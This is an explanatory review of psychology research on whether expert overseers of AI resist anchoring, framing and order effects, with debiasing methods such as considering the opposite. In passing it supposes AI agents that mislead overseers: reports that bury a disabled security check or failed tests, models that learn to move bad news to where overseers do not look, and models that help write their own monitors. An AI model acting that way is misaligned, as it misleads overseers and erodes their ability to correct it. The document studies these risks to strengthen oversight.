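# Can expert overseers be trained to resist manipulation of their judgments by AI outputs?

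## What do people who oversee AI judge, and how can their judgment be steered?

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces or does and step in when something is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe two activities: monitoring, which means comparing a system's behaviour with some standard, and intervening, for example by correcting an output or halting a process. Oversight can apply to a single case, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's AI-written report, or to all later patients, as when a developer watches error rates for weeks and then retrains the system.

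Overseers often judge an AI system using material that the system itself supplies. A person who checks an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, editing files and running commands) may well start from the agent's own account of what it did. Decades of psychology experiments show that people's judgments shift with the order of the evidence, its wording and the first number they see. A system that writes the account determines all three. In oversight, manipulation means shifting a judgment by means that have no bearing on whether it is correct. Order, wording and omission can all do this.

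### Monitors, judges and red-teamers

An overseer is anyone whose judgment of an AI system's output or conduct is meant to catch errors or misbehaviour. How much the system controls depends on the overseer's job.

A monitor reviews what a model has done or proposes to do, usually from logs, summaries or requests for approval. Monitors mostly do not choose the questions they judge, because the user sets the task, the agent decides how to do it, and requests for approval arise when the agent needs permission it doesn't have. The agent also writes and arranges most of the material, including its plan, its stated reasoning and its report of the result. Raw logs are an exception, since software can record events in order, but they are long and grow quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users approve one request after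 another until they stop looking closely. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that human auditors find it hard to stay alert for rare failures when nearly everything they see is fine, and that they may not know the code under review.

A judge decides which answer or argument is right, often without the expertise to settle it alone. Someone else, typically a researcher or the company training the model, picks the question, and AI systems write the arguments. The rules fix who speaks when, but each AI decides what to put first in its own turn. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer, which had an even chance of being wrong in the experiments that *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers. People who compare pairs of chatbot replies so that a developer can train on their preferences are also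 judges.

A red-teamer probes a model for failures, choosing which questions to ask and in what order. But what each reply opens with and what it omits still depend on the model. The value of choosing the questions depends on how well people choose them. AISI lists as an open problem whether people judge the accuracy of a strong model's answers better when they can question it, and whether they tend to ask the most informative questions.

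All of these jobs get harder as models improve. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are, usually with help from AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. For example, a model might write code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The usual strategy is to turn a hard judgment into easier ones. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling split a problem into parts that people can check. Debate relies on an opponent to find the flaw, so the judge only has to assess the point in dispute. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second model watches a conversation and sends the user private advice. All of these methods still depend heavily on the quality of human judgment. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell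 (2019) expected debate to help strong judges reach answers they could not have found alone, but to magnify weak judges' biases, because the debaters would learn to appeal to them. They did not know which kind of judge most people are.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number or position on a later estimate. Suppose a coding agent gives reviewers a large program with a note that it probably contains "about 100" defects, but for some reviewers, chosen at random, the figure in the note is "about 500". Those shown the lower figure estimate 180 defects on average, and those shown the higher one estimate 300. Since the program is the same, the difference comes from the note.

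The anchoring index expresses this as a share of the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (mean estimate after the high anchor − mean estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Here the index is (300 − 180) / (500 − 100) = 120 / 400 = 0.30. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved apart as far as the anchors did. Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the measure in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), using medians instead of means. They first had one group of students estimate 15 quantities with no anchor, and used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors. A separate group then said whether each true value was above or below an anchor before estimating it. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that the groups had 53 and 103 students and that estimates shifted towards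 the anchors on every item.

The index varies a lot between questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes two classic anchoring questions. When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, people gave an average answer of 48.22 after the anchor 65 and 26.36 after the anchor 12, an index of 0.41. When asked the height of the tallest redwood, they answered 839 feet after the anchor 1,000 and 165 feet after the anchor 85, an index of 0.74. A score on one question is therefore not a reliable measure of how easily an overseer can be led.

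Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 effect sizes and found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. It remained large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect was weaker, and sometimes absent, when the anchor was a random number, but this offers overseers little protection because a model's figures look relevant and often are. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, gave players of a mobile forecasting game accurate hints, such as a share's highest or lowest price on one day the week before. The anchoring index still averaged 0.61. On twelve further questions, they replaced the facts with an invented prediction from a named member of the game's staff, and the effect was stronger.

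Some of that movement is sensible, because a reviewer who knows little about a program should lean towards the figure from a tool with a good record. The index measures how far people move towards a number, but not whether they were wrong to move. In the defects example they were wrong, because the numbers were assigned at random.

### Framing and order effects

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. An agent can report that its program "passes 97 of 100 tests" or that it "fails 3 of 100". If a monitor would approve the program on the first description and hold it back on the second, the decision depends on the wording. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) sorts framing effects into types. This one is attribute framing, which describes a single property in positive or negative terms. In the standard example,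 which *Double Attribute Frames* uses, people like ground beef better when it is described as "85% lean" than as "15% fat". Both descriptions in each pair are accurate, so an overseer who checks the agent's statements only for accuracy will find nothing to object to.

Descriptions of the model can have a similar effect, though they differ in the facts they state as well as in their wording. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with a language model after reading a page that described it accurately, as more capable than it was, or as less capable than it was. Before starting, people who had read the favorable description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unfavorable one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present. The quality of people's work depended on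 the model they actually used.

An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the sequence in which the same evidence is presented. Suppose an agent fixed the bug it was asked to fix but also switched off a security check. A report can open with the fix and mention the security check in its last paragraph, or the reverse. Sometimes early items count for more, which is called primacy, and sometimes late items do, which is called recency. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes a 1946 experiment in which Solomon Asch read out lists of character traits, and the traits near the start did more to shape people's impressions. Auditing resembles monitoring in that evidence arrives piece by piece. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) considers a model in which order should make no difference as long as all the evidence points the same way. In that model, order starts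 to matter when the evidence is mixed, as it is when an agent did its job and also did something it should not have.

A more recent experiment comes close to what monitors face. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI-written summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews, and varied which came first. The summaries moved opinions more when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them. They were judging products like dog leashes and garbage bags, with nothing at stake, but people who check AI output also often see a summary first and the source below it.

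### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Anchoring, framing and order effects come from a message's numbers, wording and sequence, while automation bias comes from the sender being a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), people sometimes do this even when the output clearly contradicts common sense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of flight crews who followed automated recommendations they would not have arrived at themselves, and who cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also cites dermatologists whose accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

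Confirmation bias is the overseer's own tendency to seek and favour evidence for what they already believe, and it can occur without any influence from the model. A red-teamer who has more or less decided that a model is safe can spend a day asking questions that a safe model and an unsafe one would answer the same way. Irving and Askell worried that a debate judge with enough of this bias would accept misleading sources and then refuse to hear why they were misleading.

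Experimenters can tell these effects apart by what they vary. They isolate automation bias by keeping a recommendation the same and changing whether it appears to come from a machine or a person. For confirmation bias, they give the same evidence to readers who start from different beliefs. In ordinary use, the effects occur together. When an agent reports "about 100 defects", the number is an anchor, and the reviewer may defer to it because it came from a machine. A reviewer who has accepted the figure may then look for signs that the program is fairly sound.

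### Changing the person or changing the presentation

Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2025), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments on reducing such errors and divided the remedies by how they work. Debiasing changes the decision-maker, through training, warnings or feedback. One common technique is to consider the opposite, which means stating reasons why one's first judgment could be wrong before settling on it. Choice architecture leaves the person alone and changes how a decision or its information is presented. Making the better option the default is choice architecture. So is showing recruiters several candidates side by side instead of one at a time, which in one experiment reduced gender bias. (Other writers use "debiasing" for both.)

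Choice architecture, on this definition, needs a choice architect who already knows which option is less biased. That requirement is hard to meet in oversight, because a monitor is needed only when nobody knows whether the agent's program is safe to run. Fasolo and colleagues therefore propose debiasing for decisions that are uncertain, complex or still at an early stage, before a best option has emerged, and choice architecture for stable decisions with a known answer. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they found no experiment that directly compared the two approaches. Some changes to the presentation don't require knowing the answer. A review tool can always show passes and failures together, and it can make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, a procedure known as deciding first.

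The larger difficulty is that the choice architect in AI oversight may be the model under review. In a company, it would be a manager or designer who presumably wants good decisions. Here, the model may write the summary, order the options and recommend one of them. Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers build agents to "surface their own processing on their own terms". Training, if it works, stays with the overseer however the information is presented, but better presentation protects the overseer only while someone other than the model controls it. That control can be lost without anyone deciding to give it up. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its models are not yet able to scheme, points out that AI systems may help write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI. Oversight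 would then depend partly on the systems it is supposed to check.

### Why manipulation needs no intent

A model can learn to steer people's judgment without any intent to mislead them. Developers commonly train language models on human approval. The model produces answers, people choose the ones they prefer, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Suppose raters compare two reports of the same work. One opens with the 3 failed tests, and the other opens with the 97 passes and mentions the failures in its last line. If raters pick the second report 55 times in 100, training will favour reports that bury failures, even though no one chose that outcome. Careless errors by raters tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias that most raters share keeps pushing training in the same direction. Irving and Askell noted in 2019 that a system trained this way might have no notion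 of truth apart from the answers people call best, and so could mislead them without deceiving them on purpose.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to agents in daily use. Tired overseers approve quickly, especially when a plan reads fluently. If developers count those approvals as successes and train on them, the next version will write more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, and its overseers will scrutinise even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it; experiments on models trained on human approval test it more directly. Human feedback can also make models more candid if raters mark down outputs that bury failures.

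Whether an AI hides bad news intentionally still affects how long a defence will work. If overseers learn to read the last line first, an AI that puts bad news there out of habit from training will keep doing so, but one that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could move the bad news somewhere else.

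## Are experts less prone to anchoring, framing and order effects?

A developer worried about this kind of steering might start by hiring overseers who know the subject, such as security engineers to review an agent's code or biologists to judge its answers about pathogens. Experts catch errors that other people miss, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are harder to steer. To test whether they are, researchers give experts and laypeople the same case, change a detail that should make no difference, and measure how far each group's answers move. In studies of estate agents, doctors, philosophers and others, the experts' answers have usually moved about as far as the laypeople's.

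### Estate agents and judges

In 1987 Northcraft and Neale took estate agents and business students through a house and asked them to value it. Some saw a high asking price and others a low one. The anchoring index (the difference in average valuations as a percentage of the difference in asking prices) was 41% for the agents and 48% for the students, according to Keller Center's *Thinking, Fast and Slow in Real Estate Sales*, which summarises Daniel Kahneman's account of the experiment. The agents said they had ignored the asking price, while the students admitted that it had influenced them. Expert overseers could likewise be wrong when they say that a model's figure did not influence their judgment.

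A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found a higher anchoring index of 67% for professional agents. But asking prices carry some information because sellers often know what similar houses sell for, so not all of the agents' movement toward those prices is a mistake.

Prison sentences allow a cleaner test, since experimenters can take the anchor from someone who plainly knows nothing about the case. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment in which a computer science student, in the role of prosecutor, demanded either 34 or 12 months for the same crime. Judges who considered the 34-month demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, an anchoring index of roughly 0.35.

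The same three researchers reported three experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In the first, the demand again came from an irrelevant source. In the second, they told the legal professionals taking part that the number was random, and in the third the participants produced it themselves by throwing dice. According to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the dice were loaded to total 3 or 9, and the average sentence was about 5 months after a 3 and 8 months after a 9. Sentences moved towards the demand in all three experiments, and neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect.

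These experiments were small, with 42, 39 and 52 participants. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* estimates the three effects at 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80 standard deviations, but its confidence interval for the second runs from barely above zero to about twice the estimate. The finding is also surprising because *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that random numbers anchor judgments weakly, and sometimes not at all. Evidence that judges anchor on demands from prosecutors and plaintiffs is much broader than evidence that they anchor on dice.

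Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 effects from 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. In studies that compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, the average effect was 0.64 standard deviations for laypeople and 0.49 for legal professionals. In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, the averages were 0.94 and 0.84. The effect was about a quarter smaller for professionals in the first set and a tenth smaller in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. Few studies gave the same case to both groups, so the comparison is mostly between professionals in one experiment and laypeople in another, who saw different cases and anchors. There were also signs that journals had favoured positive results, which would mean the true effects are smaller for both groups.

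An earlier meta-analysis of negotiation experiments (Orr and Guthrie, 2006) also found that professional negotiators were less anchored than others, but the difference was not significant. Since the difference has repeatedly been in the same direction, professionals may well have a small advantage, but by these estimates they still show most of the anchoring effect.

### Doctors and intelligence analysts

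In a 1982 experiment, McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gives patients better long-term odds, but some die during or soon after the operation. 84% of the doctors chose surgery when the description gave the share of patients who survive it, compared with 50% when it gave the share who die. Patients and business students shifted similarly, so knowing about surgical risk did not protect the doctors from the effect of the wording.

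Many later experiments use the "Asian disease" problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. In it, a disease will kill a known number of people unless the authorities act, and respondents choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. People tend to choose the certain result when the results are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

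Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, cite two earlier findings on who is prone to framing effects. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis found no significant difference between groups of participants. Reyna and colleagues (2014) found that intelligence analysts were more prone to framing effects than college students were, and more confident in their choices. Reyna and colleagues' explanation is that as people gain experience, they rely more on the gist of an option ("some people live for certain") and less on the exact numbers, and rewording an option can change its gist without changing the numbers. If that is right, an experienced monitor who has learned to read reports quickly for their main point could be easier to sway than a novice who works through every figure.

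### Philosophers

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects about as large in philosophers as in two comparison groups, although philosophers should be hard to sway. They are trained to notice when two cases differ only in wording, and many have taught or written about the problems that psychologists use in these experiments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 study to give expertise and reflection the best chance of helping.

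The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each first judged two versions of the trolley problem, in random order. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. The other version was either Push, in which someone can stop the boxcar by pushing a hiker into its path, or Drop, in which someone can stop it by dropping a person into its path through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1, extremely morally good, to 7, extremely morally bad.

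The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to a reflection condition, in which they had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. The researchers also asked them to think of arguments for and against their first reaction, and to consider how they would respond to other versions of the case or "different ways of describing the case". Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

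Order had a large effect on ratings of Switch. On average, participants rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 when they saw Switch first and 4.2 when they saw it after Push or Drop, a gap of 0.62 standard deviations. The effects on Push and Drop were smaller, at 0.18 and 0.31 standard deviations. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. Among those who judged Push and Switch, 24% rated both actions the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. The philosophers' order effects were not significantly smaller than the other group's, although the sample was large enough to detect even a fairly small difference.

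Participants then answered two problems of the Asian disease type. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people. Programme A saves 200 for certain, while Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Another version of this problem describes the same programmes by how many people will die. Among philosophers answering their first such problem, 79% chose the gamble when the outcomes were given as deaths and 32% when they were given as lives saved. In the other group, the figures were 83% and 43%. The change in wording shifted the philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points and the other group's by 40, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

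Reflection did not reduce either effect. It did change people's answers, since those in the reflection condition were less likely to give both trolley cases the same rating (39% against 54%), but the order of the cases influenced them as much as it influenced people who answered at their own pace. The instructions come close to asking people to consider the opposite, so this result counts against relying on a brief prompt of that kind. It is weaker evidence against more thorough reflection, because participants spent only about a minute on each case and had nothing at stake.

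Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether greater expertise reduced these effects. Of the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with the trolley problem and the moral principle most often used to analyse it, and 20% called themselves experts on both. For framing effects and loss aversion, the figures were 62% and 13%. Order and framing effects were no smaller among the familiar, the self-described experts, or those who said their opinions had been stable before the experiment. If anything, the order effect was larger among professors who specialised in ethics. When Switch came first, 26% of them rated the two trolley cases the same, compared with 56% when it came second. For all other philosophers, the shift was from 42% to 52%. The difference between these two shifts just missed significance and was one of many comparisons, so it does not show that specialising in ethics makes people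 easier to sway. The subgroups were also too small to rule out a modest benefit from expertise. For example, only about 65 philosophers called themselves experts on framing effects and loss aversion.

The 2015 study did not replicate the 2012 finding that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine says that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than to kill someone as a side effect of saving them. Depending on the order, 46% or 62% endorsed it in the 2012 study, compared with 59% or 62% in the 2015 study. In both studies, the order affected judgments about the cases themselves.

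### Is the comparison fair to experts?

Mandel (2014) argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If the experts read the wordings this way, the certain option was better in the first than in the second, and it made sense to switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem as on the first, but people's second answers moved towards those typical of the opposite wording, which they had just seen. They add that experts on framing presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact.

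In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini objects to testing expertise with famous cases. A philosopher who has argued about the trolley problem for years and a chemist who has never heard of it face different mental tasks, even if they read the same text, so similar results from the two need not mean that expertise is useless. She was responding to the earlier studies, and the 2015 results answer part of her objection. If familiarity had been masking an advantage, the philosophers who didn't know the cases should have done better, but there was no sign that they did.

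Rini also suggests that expertise might lie less in having better first reactions than in using them better, for instance by discarding the unreliable ones before building a theory on the rest. A code reviewer may likewise form a biased first impression of a program and then correct it while running tests and talking to colleagues. This point is harder to answer with a survey. Most of the experiments described here measure one person's answer to a short text, so they would miss any advantage that appears only at that later stage.

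Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested a wider range of effects. In a preregistered experiment, moral philosophers and laypeople each judged five scenarios, which were framed to raise or lower their agreement with a moral claim. In one scenario, a man could make a noise that would save five swimmers from a shark but lead to a fisherman's death. Some participants read that the noise would result in "the five swimmers being saved", and others that it would result in "the fisherman being killed". This difference in wording had a significant effect on the laypeople but not on the philosophers. The disease problem produced the largest framing effect of the five scenarios, and swayed both groups.

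Across all five scenarios, the framing moved laypeople somewhat more than philosophers, but the difference was not significant. The philosophers' advantage in the shark case is also uncertain. Horvath and Wiegmann did not correct for testing five effects, and with a correction the result for laypeople would no longer be significant. Even if it were, a significant effect in laypeople and none in philosophers would not by itself prove that the groups differ. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had found that both philosophers and laypeople judge an action differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. This was one of the five effects Horvath and Wiegmann tested, but they found it in neither group and think it probably does not exist.

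They suspect that philosophers have an advantage on some problems, but argue that nobody can tell in advance which ones. A developer choosing overseers would have the same difficulty. Even if a security engineer resists one kind of misleading wording, the developer would still have to test the engineer on other kinds.

The clearest evidence that expertise can reduce anchoring comes from *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, which trained some participants to estimate a quantity by eye before exposing them to anchors. The trained participants were less susceptible to the anchors than the untrained ones. Comparisons of existing professionals with laypeople can't separate the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups, a problem the experiment avoids by training its own experts. The paper also notes that some earlier studies had found experts less anchored than novices,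 while others had found them equally or more anchored.

### When does experience produce reliable judgment?

Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied how fire commanders make decisions, proposed an explanation for such mixed results in a 2009 paper on intuitive expertise. They had started from opposite views of expert intuition but agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The signs an expert can observe must have a stable relation to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn that relation through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions to a fair degree, but stock pickers and forecasters of distant political events do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

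Most of the results above fit this account. Judges rarely learn that a sentence was two months too long, and there may be no correct length. Rini cites an argument by Weinberg and colleagues (2010) that philosophical training is unlikely to provide the kind of feedback that builds resistance to distortion. Estate agents do see what houses sell for, but buyers also see the asking price. If the asking price pulls buyers' offers towards it, the sale will seem to confirm the valuation of an agent who stayed close to it. Kahneman and Klein discuss an extreme case of misleading feedback, a doctor whose predictions that patients would develop typhoid came true because he infected them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

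These experiments fit Kahneman and Klein's account only loosely, however. None of them varied the quality of feedback while holding everything else constant, and Kahneman and Klein were explaining when intuition is accurate, not when it resists an irrelevant number. An expert could be far more accurate than a novice and still give a higher estimate after a high anchor than after a low one.

People who oversee AI only partly meet the two conditions. Someone who reviews an agent's code finds out within minutes if it crashes. But if the reviewer approves a program that runs well and contains a security hole, the hole may go unnoticed for months, or forever, and the approval looks like a success in the meantime. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman contrasts anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who hear little about the diseases they failed to detect.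 Monitors, like radiologists, hear little about the most important failures they miss. Red-teamers know at once when an attack has worked, but when one fails they can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the question was a poor one. Judges can get feedback by practising on questions with known answers, but they are needed for questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

Regular cues are also hard to find, because developers replace their models every few months. A phrase that usually signalled trouble in one model's reports may not signal it in the next model's. Training on human approval makes this worse. If overseers learn to distrust a certain kind of vague wording and mark it down, later models will use it less, even if the underlying faults remain. Fire commanders don't have this problem, because fires don't change in response to what commanders have learned to notice.

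Kahneman and Klein add that people are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, without knowing which parts are which. An engineer with twenty years' experience has probably had good feedback on whether code works, but almost none on whether an AI agent's account of that code leaves something out. Developers could supply some of this feedback by planting known faults in the material overseers review and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. But overseers would only be practising on faults that someone had thought to plant, which may differ from those a capable model would leave.

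## Which interventions reduce anchoring?

Expertise offers little protection against anchoring, but some kinds of training and changes to procedure reduce it. In a large experiment, requiring people to state two reasons why a number could be wrong reduced their anchoring on it by between a third and a half. Warnings and extra time have mostly made no difference. Much of this research grew out of a disagreement about why a number pulls estimates towards it, because each explanation implies different remedies.

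### Two explanations and what they predict

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon, which is known as the insufficient adjustment account. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich. In this version, a person checks whether the anchor seems plausible, moves some distance away if it doesn't, and repeats this until they reach a plausible value. In the earlier example of a coding agent's note about defects, suppose a reviewer would find anything from 180 to 300 defects plausible. The reviewer would stop at 300 when adjusting down from "about 500", and at 180 when adjusting up from "about 100". If this account is right, people should anchor less when they have the time to keep adjusting and a reason to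 do so, such as a warning or a prize for accuracy, and more when they are rushed or distracted.

The main rival explanation is selective accessibility. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) illustrates it with car prices. People asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first consider whether it costs exactly that, which brings to mind evidence that fits, such as Mercedes and BMWs. That evidence is still on their minds when they name a price. Similarly, a reviewer who reads "about 500" might think first of the messiest parts of the program. Trying harder may not help a reviewer who has mostly thought of evidence that fits the anchor, but considering evidence against it should.

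For some years psychologists used both accounts. In *Are adjustments insufficient?*, Epley and Gilovich (2004) argued that people adjust from anchors they come up with themselves and know to be close but wrong, as when someone estimates the freezing point of vodka by starting from water's, 0°C. Anchors that come from someone else, which would include an AI's, were thought to work through selective accessibility. Röseler and colleagues report that researchers have since dropped this distinction. They also regard selective accessibility as falsified, partly because another team could not replicate one of its key results.

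Röseler and colleagues tested insufficient adjustment, the idea that people move away from an anchor step by step and stop too soon. If this is right, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. They ran four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no such effect in any of them. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints that were about half or double the true figure. Some had two minutes for a list of 30 rivers, less than the fastest person in a pilot had needed. On the six rivers used in the analysis, estimates after high hints exceeded those after low hints by 1,629 km in the hurried group and 1,507 km in the other. The difference between the groups was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.38.

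This result doesn't rule out a small effect, and the hurried group may have adjusted faster instead of stopping earlier. In another study, people marked the distance between two cities on a line on the screen, and their answers shifted away from the anchors instead of toward them. Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current version of insufficient adjustment theory, although they expect a better adjustment model to replace it. Because both explanations are in doubt, neither is a safe guide to training overseers. The timing results suggest that giving reviewers longer with each report won't by itself reduce the influence of a figure in it, though they could use the time to check the figure.

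### Warnings and prizes

*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) reported five studies in which an uninformative number shifted people's estimates, even when nobody asked them to compare it with the quantity they were estimating, as long as they paid enough attention to it. Wilson and colleagues also tried offering a prize for the best estimate, and warning people that the number could distort their answers and in which direction. According to Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, neither reduced anchoring. They suggest that people need to know the size of a bias as well as its direction to correct for it, and a warning doesn't tell them the size. The estate agents who were sure they had ignored the asking price would have made no correction.

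Epley and Gilovich (2005) reported a partial exception, in which warnings and rewards reduced anchoring on numbers people had thought of themselves but not on numbers given to them. Röseler and colleagues later ran three replications with 657 people and found no evidence that warnings affected either kind of anchoring (*Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, 2024). FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a record of replication attempts, lists another failed replication by a different team. Even if the original finding held, it would be of little use to overseers, because the numbers they need to resist usually come from the model.

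The evidence on rewards is more mixed. When Schley and Weingarten compared published experiments, those that paid people for accuracy tended to find less anchoring, or none. But those experiments may also differ from the others in many other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoided this problem by varying rewards and other features of the task within a single preregistered study of 1,968 people, and found that rewards had little or no effect.

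One possible exception is a 1983 experiment by Kruglanski and Freund, in which people who were more worried about how others would evaluate them anchored less. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer point out that these participants could work out the right answer by analysing the problem, whereas in most anchoring experiments effort can't produce it. A reviewer who can settle a question by running the program's tests may therefore benefit from a stronger reason to run them, but extra motivation probably won't help one who has to guess how many defects the tests have missed.

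### Considering the opposite

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tried giving people contrary evidence instead of more motivation. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent to 60 car mechanics and dealers, 51 of whom had worked in the trade for over ten years. He asked what the car was worth, supposedly to decide whether to repair it, and told some of them that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000. He also told half of the experts that a friend considered his price too low (if it was 2,800) or too high (if it was 5,000), and then asked them for reasons against his price.

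Without this question, the average valuations were 2,520 marks after the low figure and 3,563 after the high one, a gap of 1,043 marks and an anchoring index of 0.47. With the question, the averages were 2,783 and 3,130, a gap of 347 marks and an index of 0.16. The question therefore removed two-thirds of the effect in experts who had the car in front of them. However, each of the four groups had only 15 experts, so the true reduction could be much smaller. Some experts may also have responded to the friend's opinion rather than to their own arguments. Those who gave more arguments against the high price tended to name lower values, but this link was weak and did not appear for the low price.

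In a second experiment, 31 students judged how likely two political events were, one of them Chancellor Kohl's re-election, after comparing each probability with 20% or 80%. The researchers told them that a device like a wheel of fortune had picked these numbers. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. Arguments in favour raised the estimates and arguments against lowered them, whichever anchor the students had seen. But listing arguments did not significantly shrink the gap between estimates made after the 20% anchor and those made after the 80% anchor, although an experiment this small could easily have missed a real change.

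Considering the opposite may therefore leave the anchor's effect in place and add a second effect in the other direction. This helps when the number is misleading, but, as Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer acknowledge, it can push a good estimate away from the truth when the number is right. An overseer who argues against every figure in an agent's report will come to doubt some accurate ones.

The best evidence on how well the technique works comes from *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020), an online experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. In one scenario, participants set the maximum number of days for answering citizens' emails, after considering whether it should be more or less than 2 days, or more or less than 90. In the other, they rated a subordinate's performance out of 100 after seeing a low or a high figure. Some participants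 first had to write down two reasons why the number might be too low or too high.

| Task | Average after low and high anchor, no reasons | Average after low and high anchor, two reasons | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | 3.69 and 23.73 | 5.20 and 19.00 | 31% |
| Performance rating | 69.69 and 88.24 | 71.73 and 81.56 | 47% |

In both tasks, most of the improvement came from people who had seen the high anchor. The scenarios were short and fictional, and neither had a correct answer, so the results show that people anchored less but not that they judged better. But with about 300 people in each group, these estimates are much more reliable than the estimate of a two-thirds reduction among the car experts. The technique was also simple to use, since people only had to fill in two boxes, without a trainer or course. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite an educational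 intervention for public servants that had failed to overcome anchoring.

The researchers asked for only two reasons because a longer list can backfire. In an earlier study of hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, listing two reasons reduced the bias but listing ten did not. People who struggle to fill a long list may conclude that the anchor was right. A review form that demands ten objections to every figure could therefore work worse than one that asks for two.

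In these experiments, the researchers told people which way to argue. Nagtegaal and colleagues did so because earlier work had found this more effective than asking for reasons in general. This is harder to apply in oversight, because a reviewer who reads "about 100 defects" doesn't know whether the figure is too low or too high. It might be reasonable to assume that an agent undercounts its own mistakes, but if the agent is overcautious, that assumption would make the reviewer's estimate worse. Asking for one reason in each direction would avoid the guess, although none of these experiments tested this.

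### Games, videos and watching someone else

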